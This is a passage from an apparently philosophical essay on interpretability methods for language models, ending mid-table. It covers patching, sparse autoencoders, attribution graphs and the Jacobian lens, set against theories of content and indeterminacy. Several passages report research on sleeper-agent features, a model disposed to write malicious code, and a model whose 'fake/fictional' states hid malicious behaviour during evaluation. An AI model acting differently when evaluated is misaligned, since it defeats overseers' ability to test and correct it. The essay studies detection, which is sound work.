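1. The researchers run the model on the sentence and record its activations. It answers "Paris".
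2. They run it again, but corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and it no longer answers "Paris".
3. They repeat the corrupted run, restoring the original activations at one place in the network at a time.
4. They measure how far each restoration brings back the answer "Paris".

Restoring the activation for the final word in the last layer works best, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The next most effective activations are typically in a particular middle layer. The researchers infer from this that the middle layer is important for representing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

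Researchers can then edit the fact by adjusting that layer until it tends to produce "Rome". The edited model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and gives related advice, such as to fly to Rome to see it, which suggests that the edit changed more than a single phrase. However, Chalmers reports that the edit works in only one direction. If a prompt begins "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "The Eiffel Tower". Edits can also depend on particular words, so "cheese" and "fromage" need separate edits.

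A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could answer questions that started from either the tower or the city. The label "belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is therefore too strong. The label "state that leads from the Eiffel Tower to Paris" is less interesting but fits the results better. Newer attempts to remove knowledge have a similar problem. According to Barez and colleagues, methods that erase a concept from a model, such as PISCES, may leave some related abilities accessible to certain prompts.

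Patching shows that an activation matters but not how the model computed it or what other routes lead to the same answer. It is also slow, because a researcher must rerun the model for each place she wants to test. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, describes a faster approximation called *attribution patching*. It uses gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an activation changed very slightly. It is less precise, but researchers can use it to examine many more components.

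### Sparse autoencoders

With probes and causal tracing, a researcher chooses what to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates and leaves the labelling until afterwards. In its simplest form, it has two steps:

f = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Bf + b

Here x is an activation from the language model, f is a list of feature activities much longer than x, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The autoencoder learns the matrices A and B and the lists a and b. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x while penalising the total activity in f, so that most features are inactive at any time. Each column of B gives the direction of one feature.

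Chalmers estimates that each activation in the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, had somewhat more than 10,000 numbers (Anthropic hasn't published the exact figure). The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which around 100 were active at a given time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude did much of the interpreting. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs appeared to have their own feature.

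Claude 3 Sonnet could presumably still discuss a borough that had no feature on the list, and Chalmers suggests that a larger autoencoder with more training might find some of the missing concepts. So a researcher who searches the list for deception and finds nothing hasn't shown that the model has no state with that role.

The evidence for the "Golden Gate Bridge" label came partly from the inputs that activated the feature and partly from the effects of turning it up. Together these make a better case than either would alone, but they measure different things. Other bridges also activated the feature weakly, while turning it up had an effect on Claude that was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher who gave more weight to the weak activations might have chosen a broader label.

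More recent work uses autoencoders to compare models. In 2026, Wang and colleagues looked for features that were more active after a model had received additional training, then intervened on them to identify which ones caused misaligned behaviour. This addresses the sleeper-agent problem without researchers having to guess beforehand how the dangerous state will appear. Barez and colleagues warn that current methods can mistake an old feature for a new one. If additional training only rotates a feature's direction, the comparison may show one feature disappearing and another appearing. They also cite evidence that many features play no causal role in the model.

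### Attribution graphs

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together perform a task. In 2022, researchers used patching to trace the circuit that helps a small model complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They described the circuit by its parts of the network, such as individual attention operations. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that traces connections between labelled features and draws them as an *attribution graph*.

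Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a part that processes each token's vector separately. The researchers train a second network, called a *transcoder*, to produce the same outputs as these parts from the same inputs, using only a few active features. Unlike an autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation, a transcoder copies a step in the computation. For a particular prompt, researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's answer. They discard the small contributions and label the features that remain.

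Suppose a model completes "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California". An attribution graph might show a bridge feature contributing to a San Francisco feature, which contributes to "California", as well as a weaker direct connection from the bridge feature to "California". Researchers could then test the graph's predictions on the original model. If they switch off the San Francisco feature, the probability of "California" should fall, but not to zero. If they replace that feature with one for Seattle, "Washington" should become more likely. Passing both tests would support the feature labels as well as the connections, because the predictions depend on which states San Francisco and Seattle are in.

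These graphs can also show when a model's account of its own reasoning is wrong. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the answer.

The main weakness of an attribution graph is that it describes the transcoder, which may reach the same outputs as the model by different steps. Barez and colleagues think this problem will become more serious as researchers rely more on such substitutes. Each graph also usually covers a single token, so it is hard to explain behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. Training the transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and frontier models are far larger. Barez and colleagues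 would like researchers to report how much of a model they have examined. For example, researchers could say that they found no deception circuit among the strongest 10% of connections, which others can evaluate, instead of claiming that no such circuit exists, which goes beyond any evidence they are likely to have.

### Turning activations into words

In the methods described so far, a person or another model has to put a state into words. Other methods try to get the words from the network itself. The *logit lens*, from 2020, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the operation that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores for each token. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. But the middle layers may not arrange information in the way that the final operation requires, and in early layers the logit lens often produces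 nonsense.

*Patchscopes*, from 2024, copies an activation into a different prompt. That prompt might pair words with themselves, such as "cat" with "cat" and "hello" with "hello", and end with a question mark. The researcher puts the activation in place of the question mark and lets the model continue the pattern. *LatentQA*, a newer method, trains a second model to answer questions about activations. During training, the original model might receive an instruction to make its next reply evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris". The second model receives only an activation from that run and a question about how the assistant will write, and learns to answer that the reply will suggest self-assured victory.

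The answers come in complete sentences, which makes them appealing but also potentially misleading. The second model may have worked out the original prompt and guessed what a model would do with it, so its answer would be plausible even if the original model was about to do something else. Barez and colleagues report that studies in 2026 found such failures to be severe and common. Training on more varied questions, as in recent systems called activation oracles, helps the method generalise, but an answer's fluency is still weak evidence that it describes the activation.

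In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that measures effects directly. Their *Jacobian lens* asks which words an activation tends to make a model say, either immediately or later. The calculation starts with the effect of a very small change to an activation in layer ℓ at position t in a text. The change spreads through the later layers and alters the final layer's activations at that position and at the positions after it. A matrix called the Jacobian describes these effects. The researchers average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

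J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's normal output step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. The researchers used an average because an activation may promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text, and they wanted states that the model could put into words in many situations, whether or not it did so in this one.

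Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". It counted to five, but the lens also showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which weren't in the prompt or the answer. In another prompt, they told a model to calculate 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence. Dehaene and colleagues recount that the lens showed 9 and then 7.

The method also allowed a successor to the Othello experiment in Claude, a large commercial model. While Claude was processing a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the component of its activations associated with "Spanish" with the one associated with "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the corresponding word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the country's currency before the euro. But when it only had to continue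 the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

The first three results strongly support the label "Spanish", because the state led to the right answers to quite different questions. The last result shows that the label has limits, because something else in the network was enough to keep Claude writing Spanish. It would be misleading to say without qualification that the researchers had changed what language Claude took the passage to be in.

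Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the states that the lens picks out. According to Dehaene and colleagues, these states account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. About 25 words can be active together, but many overlap, and a later analysis suggested that they amount to around six distinct ideas. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The *External commentary* also includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, on an openly available model.

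The lens works with single tokens, so its results can be ambiguous. A model might split "photoperiodism" into several tokens, and if the lens shows only "photo", a reader can't tell whether the state concerns plants or pictures. Barez and colleagues add that the lens is most informative in the middle of the network, between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly show the next word.

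### The case for doing without a theory of the whole

None of these experiments required assigning meanings, beliefs and goals to an entire model. Practitioners can argue that this is appropriate because a label is a scientific hypothesis. It predicts which new inputs will activate a state and what will happen when someone changes the state. If the predictions fail, researchers revise the label or drop it.

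In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability should produce explanations that identify causes inside a model and that evidence could disprove. Predicting the model's outputs isn't enough, since two systems can give the same answers in different ways. One program might multiply 7 by 8 by looking up the answer, and another by adding 7 eight times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an explanation to match the model's intermediate activations at each layer too, a property they call *explanatory faithfulness*.

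Researchers are unusually well placed to meet this standard because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, they can observe every part of a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change whatever they like. Davidson's interpreter had only a speaker's behaviour and surroundings to work with, and she considered all her hypotheses together partly because she had so few other ways to test them. A researcher who isn't sure whether a state stands for the colour of the tile on e4 can change that state alone and see whether the model's moves change.

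Local hypotheses can also improve without waiting for a complete theory. Barez and colleagues give an example from small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The hours on a clock form such a group, in which 9 and 5 combine to make 2. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the algorithm the networks used. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. Barez and colleagues conclude that such findings are the best explanations so far rather than final ones.

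This is a good defence of the method, but it makes at least one general assumption about models, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *principle of explanatory optimism*. The principle is that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when the networks generalise beyond their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and think mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless without it. Success with one square in Othello supports it only slightly.

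Practitioners also object to Chalmers's proposal for thought logging because a list of beliefs would leave out differences that matter. Suppose two networks both answer yes when asked whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or London. One has stored the answer to that exact question. The other retrieves the tower's location, Paris, and applies a general procedure for questions containing "or". If beliefs are dispositions to give certain answers, the log will contain the same entry for both networks, that the tower is in Paris or London.

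Suppose researchers edit the tower's location to Rome in each network. The second network will start to answer no, but the first may keep answering yes because its answer to this question never depended on the edited entry. A researcher could have predicted this difference from the mechanisms but not from the log alone. Counting the computing steps behind each answer, and logging only the beliefs that need few steps, wouldn't help much, because the researcher would then be describing mechanisms anyway, in less convenient terms.

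The swap from Spanish to French gives this objection some experimental support. A log entry of "believes that the passage is in French" would correctly predict Claude's answer about the currency but wrongly predict the language of its next sentence. A description of two mechanisms, one for answering questions about the passage and one for continuing it, predicts both correctly.

Chalmers could reply that mechanism logging would add the missing information. But if the predictions come from mechanisms, it is unclear what entries about beliefs add. He answers that they capture what different mechanisms have in common. The people responsible for an AI system want to know whether it is planning to deceive them, and many different circuits could carry out such a plan. A complete diagram of the circuits wouldn't show which of them amounted to planning. The objection therefore shows that researchers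 need more than a log of attitudes, but not that they can do without attitudes.

### What the labels assume about content

Each method gets from a measurement to a label by way of an assumption about content, which researchers rarely state:

| Method | What researchers measure | What the label assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | How well a classifier recovers a property they have chosen | A state is about what it carries information about |
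| Activation patching | How the output changes when they copy or restore a state | A state is about the difference that it makes to the output |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which inputs activate a feature, and what turning it up does | A feature is about what its strongest examples have in common |
| Attribution graph | How much each feature contributes to later ones | A feature keeps the same content wherever it appears |
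| Activation-to-text methods | Which words a state leads a model to produce | A state is about whatever those words are about |

The first two assumptions are simple versions of the information and use theories of content. Chalmers observes that causal tracing relies almost entirely on use, while probing relies on information and brings in use only when researchers follow up with an intervention. The choice of theory makes little difference when both kinds of evidence support the same label, as with Othello-GPT, but it affects the label when they don't. The direction found by the sleeper agent probe carried a lot of information about the trigger, but there was no evidence that the model used it. Someone who thinks content requires use would therefore not call the direction a representation of the trigger. Someone who thinks information is enough could, though they still couldn't call it a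 representation of danger.

Steering experiments that set a feature to ten times its normal maximum show what it does in conditions that never occur in ordinary use. A theorist who explains a state's content by its normal role would give more weight to small changes within the usual range, or to removing the feature while the model is discussing the Golden Gate Bridge.

A cautious researcher could try to avoid these commitments by reading each label as a summary of causes and effects, much as a Wittgensteinian would. "Golden Gate Bridge feature" would then be short for something like "feature that is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and makes Claude write about it when turned up". Labels understood this way are enough for many purposes, such as building an alarm, steering a model or finding a faulty circuit.

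She would have to stop calling states mistaken. If the bridge feature responds weakly to a different bridge, that is just another fact for the summary. In Othello she can call a state wrong because the rules and the moves determine what is on e4, but then she is comparing the state with something it is supposed to match, and the summary doesn't mention what a state is supposed to match. She could say that the network's *move* was illegal and that the state caused it. This is often enough to fix the problem, as with the noun that BERT treated as a verb.

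She would also have to resist drawing conclusions from the ordinary meanings of her labels. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model disposed to write malicious code, and the Jacobian lens displayed the words "secretly" and "trick". We expect someone who acts secretly to know what others would object to, and perhaps to hide the evidence afterwards. But the summary supports only the claim that the model was in states that tend, on average, to make it produce those words. Each further expectation is a new hypothesis that needs its own test. Gurnee and colleagues ran such tests in another case, where the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while a model was being evaluated. Removing the corresponding states could bring out malicious behaviour that had been hidden. This is evidence that those states affected how the model behaved under evaluation, however we label them.

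Even the summary involves interpretation, because "makes Claude write about the Golden Gate Bridge" describes what Claude's sentences mean. If the researcher instead listed the tokens that become more likely, such as "Golden" and "Gate", she would still need to understand meaning to decide what else belongs on the list. It should also cover a sentence about "the orange bridge north of San Francisco" and a Japanese sentence about the bridge, which she can group together because she understands the languages, not because of anything in the tokens themselves. If the words in a model's output inherit their reference from human speakers, as Mandelkern and Linzen argue, she is entitled to rely on that understanding without deciding what Claude believes.

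Practitioners can therefore do without a theory of the whole model partly because people have already given meanings to the words it produces, or to the squares on an Othello board. They may not always have this help. Barez and colleagues, who define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, allow that networks may have concepts for which people have no words. A researcher who found a state representing such a concept could still record what activates it and what it does, but she would have no existing label to test. Her position would be much closer to that of Quine's linguist, because she would have to work out the state's function from its connections with other states, some of which might be equally unfamiliar.

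## Whether the evidence fixes a single interpretation

Each side in this debate can object that the other's interpretations aren't unique. If an interpreter assigns beliefs and goals to a whole system, a very different assignment might make just as much sense of what the system does. Similarly, more than one circuit might pass a researcher's tests.

Sometimes only one interpretation is right but several fit the evidence so far, and the remedy is to collect more. Indeterminacy is worse, because the rival interpretations fit every fact there is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chomsky thought translation had only the first problem, which arises in every science. Quine replied that even someone who had settled every question about nature could translate a speaker's words in rival ways, so no further fact would make one translation correct.

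### Changing what every word refers to

Suppose that the speaker with the dog and the cat acquires a hen, which she calls "Keso". At the moment the dog and the hen are asleep and the cat is awake. Theory A gives her words their obvious meanings. Theory P replaces the dog with the cat, the cat with the hen and the hen with the dog, in the predicates as well as the names:

| Expression | Theory A | Theory P |
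|---|---|---|
| "Bilo" refers to | the dog | the cat |
| "Tamu" refers to | the cat | the hen |
| "Keso" refers to | the hen | the dog |
| "sork" is now true of | the dog and the hen | the cat and the dog |

On theory P, "sork" is true of the cat if and only if the dog is asleep, of the hen if and only if the cat is asleep, and of the dog if and only if the hen is asleep. "Bilo sork" and "Keso sork" are therefore true on both theories, and "Tamu sork" is false on both. The theories will still agree when the animals wake up. If "vesh" changes in the same way, the theories agree about every simple sentence. They also agree about every sentence containing "ne" or "ka", because the truth of such a sentence depends only on whether the sentences those words apply to are true.

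The method works for any number of objects. Let π be a rule that replaces each object with another and never uses the same replacement twice. If a name refers to a and a predicate is true of the things in a set F, the new theory assigns them π(a) and π(F). Since a is in F if and only if π(a) is in π(F), every sentence keeps its truth value. Charity doesn't favor either theory, because the speaker is right equally often under both.

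In Davidson's example, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. Someone could claim that feature 31164353 represents the place 100 miles south of the Golden Gate Bridge, and reinterpret Claude's sentences about places to match. Turning the feature up wouldn't refute this, because the experiment connects the feature to Claude's words, and the new interpretation changes what those words refer to.

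The argument shows that the truth values of sentences don't determine what words refer to, but something else might. The speaker learned to use "Bilo" through her dealings with the dog, so a causal theorist has a reason to reject theory P. Putnam, who used a version of the argument against realism, held that any such constraint only adds more words to interpret, and that someone can reinterpret "cause" along with the rest. But he confuses stating a constraint with satisfying it. If reference depends on causes, "Bilo" refers to the dog because the dog has the right causal connection to the name, however anyone interprets "cause".

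### Rotating a network's activations

Networks allow a similar-looking change. Suppose that a layer has the activations (3, 1) and the next step multiplies them by the weights (2, 1) and adds the results:

(3 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 7

Now rotate both by a quarter turn, so that any pair (x, y) becomes (y, −x). The activations become (1, −3) and the weights become (1, −2):

(1 × 1) + (−3 × −2) = 7

The two versions give the same output for any activations. If a researcher labelled the first number "bridges" and the second "water", her labels would be wrong for the rotated version, where the first number does what the second did before. A smaller rotation would mix bridges and water in both numbers. So a number's position in a list of activations doesn't determine what it represents.

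*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) argues that training an autoencoder only to rebuild its input does not determine a single set of features. The features can be mixed in any reversible way, and the decoder can undo the mixing with no loss of accuracy. For example, separate features for speech and music would rebuild the input no better than two features that each blend speech with music. Sparse autoencoders reduce this freedom by penalising feature activity, but several sets of features can still score about equally well.

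The rotation changes a direction's coordinates without making its causal role arbitrary. In the original network, adding (2, 1) to the activations raises the output from 7 to 12, while adding (1, −2) leaves it at 7. After the rotation, those directions have the coordinates (1, −2) and (−2, −1), and adding them still gives 12 and 7. Some operations also make the choice of coordinates matter. If the network applied ReLU before the weights, the original activations would still give 7, but the rotated ones would give 1, because ReLU would replace their −3 with zero.

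The rotation is therefore a weaker argument than the permutation. It gives researchers a reason to avoid labelling positions, but no reason to think that the direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" could just as well represent something else.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of mechanistic explanations rule out all but one. They used networks small enough to try the possible circuits one by one. Their main example had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

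An explanation had to give the logical steps by which the network computed XOR and the neurons that carried them out. For example, the network might compute "at least one input is true" and "the inputs are not both true", then check that each is true. Or it might compute "both inputs are true" and "neither input is true", then check that each is false.

Méloux and colleagues tested both starting from the network and starting from the algorithm. When starting from the network, they counted a circuit as successful if it computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation passed if it gave every neuron a logical operation that fitted its activations, given the operations already assigned to the neurons feeding into it.

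They started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. To test a match, they patched the relevant activation from one run into another and compared the output with the result of making the same change in the algorithm. The match passed only if the two outputs agreed for every pair of inputs.

In the XOR network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers tried only two algorithms in this example, and both passed, with a combined 159 successful matches.

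The researchers then trained many more networks on XOR and other logical operations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks in which they found no explanations. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit totals are underestimates because the researchers skipped the larger circuits.

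However, some of these explanations disagree less than the totals suggest. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every match, and the two algorithms described above match the same neurons. A neuron that stands for "at least one" in the first algorithm stands for "neither" in the second, with "on" and "off" exchanged, which is a difference in labelling. The explanations disagree more seriously about which part of the network computes this value, because either of two neurons could take the role.

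They also list 24 interpretations of one circuit in that network. One of its neurons has three ranges of activity, for no inputs on, one on and two on. Half the interpretations group the middle range with the range for no inputs, so that the neuron computes "not both". The other half group it with the range for two inputs, so that the neuron computes "neither". If the rules had allowed a neuron three values, one description could have covered both. Some of the interpretations differ only over combinations of activations that no input produces. Even so, the study shows that more than one explanation can pass a demanding causal test.

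### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The paper distinguishes four causes of this problem. An estimate may vary with the sample or the settings. All the explanations a method considers may be poor. Several incompatible explanations may be equally good. Researchers may also measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by showing that a probe can read a property and concluding that the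 network computes it.

The paper's first remedy is to apply a method to networks with random weights as well as to the trained one. If researchers use B random networks, they can calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as well) / (B + 1)

A low p means that the method rarely does so well on an untrained network. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A word such as "terrible" already suggests a negative review before BERT processes it, and that information can survive random layers. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the randomised copies.

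This test removes some false discoveries, but a trained network could pass it and still have thousands of equally good explanations. The paper therefore asks researchers to specify which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they are considering, and how they measure error. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them.

In one of the paper's examples, better questions rule out all but one of three explanations. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A alone gives the right output when B is removed, and B alone does when A is removed, so A, B, and the pair all pass as circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit excludes the pair and leaves A and B tied. But if researchers set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting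 B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the pair.

In this example, the researchers knew which interventions would help. In a larger network, finding them may be the hardest part.

### What causal evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about particular cases. For example, a probe might predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, and changing those activations might change how often it refuses. Neither result shows that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or what would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it accepted.

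In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method justified. They classified claims partly by their verbs, and treated "encodes", for example, as a potentially strong causal term. But a researcher who writes "encodes" may only mean that a probe succeeded, so the result is better evidence of loose language than of false findings.

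They also connect the problem to Quine and Davidson. What an interpreter can distinguish depends on what she can do to the system. For example, a magnet can separate a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one that looks and weighs the same. Interpretations that no available interaction can separate form an *equivalence class*, and evidence can identify the class without singling out one member.

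This is a useful way to state the limits of an experiment, but it leaves open whether two members of a class differ in any real respect. For the filings, they clearly do. For theories A and P, a causal theorist will say they do, but someone who thinks only the truth of sentences matters will disagree. Pearl's hierarchy can't settle this, because it classifies evidence about causes and doesn't include a theory of content.

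### Indeterminacy and thought logging

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies the problem to Chalmers's proposal to keep a log of an AI system's attitudes:

1. According to interpretationism, a system has the attitudes that best make sense of its behaviour and internal organisation.
2. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may do this equally well, even if the interpreter assumes ideal rationality.
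3. If so, there is no unique sequence of beliefs and goals for a thought log to recover.
4. What the log contains will then depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

According to the abstract, we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one set of attitudes. Chalmers could reject interpretationism, because he treats it as one theory of content among several.

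How much this matters depends on how rival logs differ. Davidson discusses a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can attribute this to her beliefs or to how she uses the word, and Davidson thought either was acceptable if the interpreter applied it consistently. Two logs that differed only in this way would predict the same remarks.

Other disagreements would be dangerous. Suppose the system running the chemical plant closes a valve. According to one log, it wants the tank to explode and believes closing the valve will make it explode. According to another, it wants the tank to stay intact and believes closing the valve will keep it intact. The operators need to know which log is right, but both make the action rational. Someone could also produce a rival explanation of the system's later actions by swapping "explode" and "stay intact" throughout its beliefs and desires.

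### Stricter constraints

We can't choose between the two logs by assuming only that the system acts sensibly on its beliefs. Charity about those beliefs can help. Suppose that closing the valve raises the pressure, and that the system has been reading the gauges for months. If it wants the tank intact, as one of the logs has it, then it is making a persistent and inexplicable error.

But Lewis's principle of charity covers desires as well as beliefs, so it favours the log on which the system has good goals but mistaken beliefs about valves. Lewis allows for exceptions, but someone checking whether a system has bad goals shouldn't begin by assuming that it has good ones. She can apply charity only to beliefs, but then she has fewer constraints on her interpretation.

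Lewis doubted that radically different interpretations could all satisfy his principles perfectly. He said such a case would only show that we hadn't yet discovered all the constraints. This protects his view from counterexamples, but an interpreter who found such a case still wouldn't know what the missing constraint is.

In the 1980s, Lewis proposed that some properties are more *natural* than others, and that the correct interpretation assigns natural properties where it can. His reply to Putnam uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of "grue", which describes something that is green up to a certain time and blue afterwards. Green things resemble each other in a way that grue things don't, so "green" means green rather than grue. Theory P fails for the same reason, because being a cat whose owner's dog is asleep isn't a natural property.

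A preference for natural properties is a plausible reason to reject bizarre interpretations of people. It is less reliable for features, because a network may group things in unnatural ways. For the bridge feature, this preference favours the label "Golden Gate Bridge" over "the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, various landmarks", although the second describes the feature's activity better. The preference also doesn't help us choose between "not both" and "neither" for a neuron that could compute either.

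### What good interpretations have in common

Davidson didn't think indeterminacy of reference threatened meaning. He compared it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The numbers differ, but the warmer of two days is the same on both scales, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. He thought rival theories similarly describe the same facts about a speaker in different ways.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends reporting every equally good explanation. This is satisfactory only if the explanations have enough in common. Theories A and P agree on when every sentence is true, which is enough for most conversations. The original and rotated networks agree on the effects of every direction. The interpretations of the XOR neuron agree that its activity depends on how many inputs are on, which is informative. But the two logs for the chemical plant agree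 on little more than that the system will close the valve, which the operators could see without them.

### Interpretations as instruments

Another response is to judge an interpretation by whether it usefully predicts a system's behaviour, rather than ask whether it is true. This is Dennett's version of interpretationism. Two interpretations can be equally good at this, with none better, and then no further fact makes one of them the correct one. Dennett doesn't think this makes beliefs fictions, because the patterns in behaviour that they describe are real.

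Joshi and colleagues describe how someone could also use a sparse autoencoder's features for prediction and control without claiming that these features are the model's own concepts. On this view, a "deception feature" is a good one if turning it down reliably reduces deception, whether or not the model has a concept of deception.

This is a reasonable attitude to a tool that works, but rival interpretations still matter. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test and fail elsewhere. Someone who uses the deception feature to monitor a new model, or the same model on unfamiliar tasks, relies on one explanation of why it worked before. The instrumentalist can ignore differences that could never affect a prediction, such as the one between theories A and P, but she has as much reason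 as anyone else to investigate the rest.

### Whether a theory of the whole helps

Davidson's interpreter narrowed down the meaning of "sork" by finding other sentences that contained it. This suggests that interpreting more of a system reduces indeterminacy. But the permutation argument works only because the interpreter can change the names and predicates together. If she already knew that "sork" meant "is asleep", she could soon discover that "Bilo" referred to the dog.

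*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains a general result that explains both effects. If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but not enlarge it, while allowing more kinds of explanation can enlarge the set but not shrink it. A theory of the whole adds questions, because it has to account for more of the system's behaviour, and it allows more kinds of explanation, because it treats as unknown many things that a local investigation takes for granted.

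A local investigation of a network can take the meanings of its tokens for granted, as research on Othello-GPT does. Rotating the board by a half turn moves e4 to d5 and a1 to h8 but leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged, so every legal game becomes another legal game. If someone reinterpreted every internal state and output token in this way, every intervention would support the new labels as well as the old. Researchers can reject the new labels because people had already decided which token stands for which square. If an interpreter of the whole network had to work that out too, the network's play alone would give her no reason to prefer either reading.

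Interpreting the whole system therefore reduces indeterminacy only if the evidence this adds makes up for the assumptions it drops. For a language model, the most valuable assumption is that its words have their ordinary English meanings. Researchers who keep this assumption can consider more of the model at once without making every label uncertain. Starting without any such assumptions, as Lewis does with Karl, requires constraints that nobody has yet shown to be sufficient.

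### From small networks to language models

Nobody could list every circuit in a language model as Méloux and colleagues did for XOR. They also tested one larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs, but they examined circuits only in its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209. Any successful circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. This shows that a larger network can have the same problem, but they counted circuits only in a part about the size of their original examples.

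Their other results give mixed evidence on whether language models would also have many explanations. Wider networks had far more explanations, and language models are enormously wider. But when they trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations for each operation fell, at least up to four operations. They had expected this, because a network that has to compute more must use its parts more efficiently. Language models have to compute a great deal, and their range of inputs is practically unlimited, while XOR has only four, so an explanation of a language model could fail on many more inputs.

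Redundancy is a reason to expect the problem to persist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate when researchers disable one that seemed important. Such a model may have several circuits that can each produce the same behaviour, as in the example with nodes A and B. Listing all of them would then be more accurate than choosing one.

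Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should explain why. That is fair, but their experiments don't show how common the problem is in those models. A researcher can still test a particular label against the most plausible alternatives by looking for an intervention on which their predictions differ. This won't rule out reinterpretations like theory P, which make the same predictions as the original about every intervention, but it can show whether a feature responds to the bridge or to landmarks in general.

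## Whether beliefs and goals can be identified one at a time

Suppose that an AI system pays 4 points for a ticket that wins a prize if tomorrow is dry. It may give a dry day a probability of 0.5 and value the prize at 10 points, or give it a probability of 0.2 and value the prize at 25. The ticket is worth 5 points to the system either way, so both interpretations explain the purchase.

Davidson thought that a large enough pattern of choices would separate beliefs from desires, and more choices do help. Suppose the system will pay at most 5 points for the ticket, 20 for one that wins the same prize if it rains, and 25 for the prize outright. If the prize is worth the same in any weather, it must be worth 25, and the probability of a dry day must be 0.2. But suppose the prize is an umbrella, which may be worth more in the rain. Then at least two interpretations fit all three prices:

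| Probability of a dry day | Value of umbrella if dry | Value of umbrella if it rains | Ticket for a dry day | Ticket for rain | Umbrella outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
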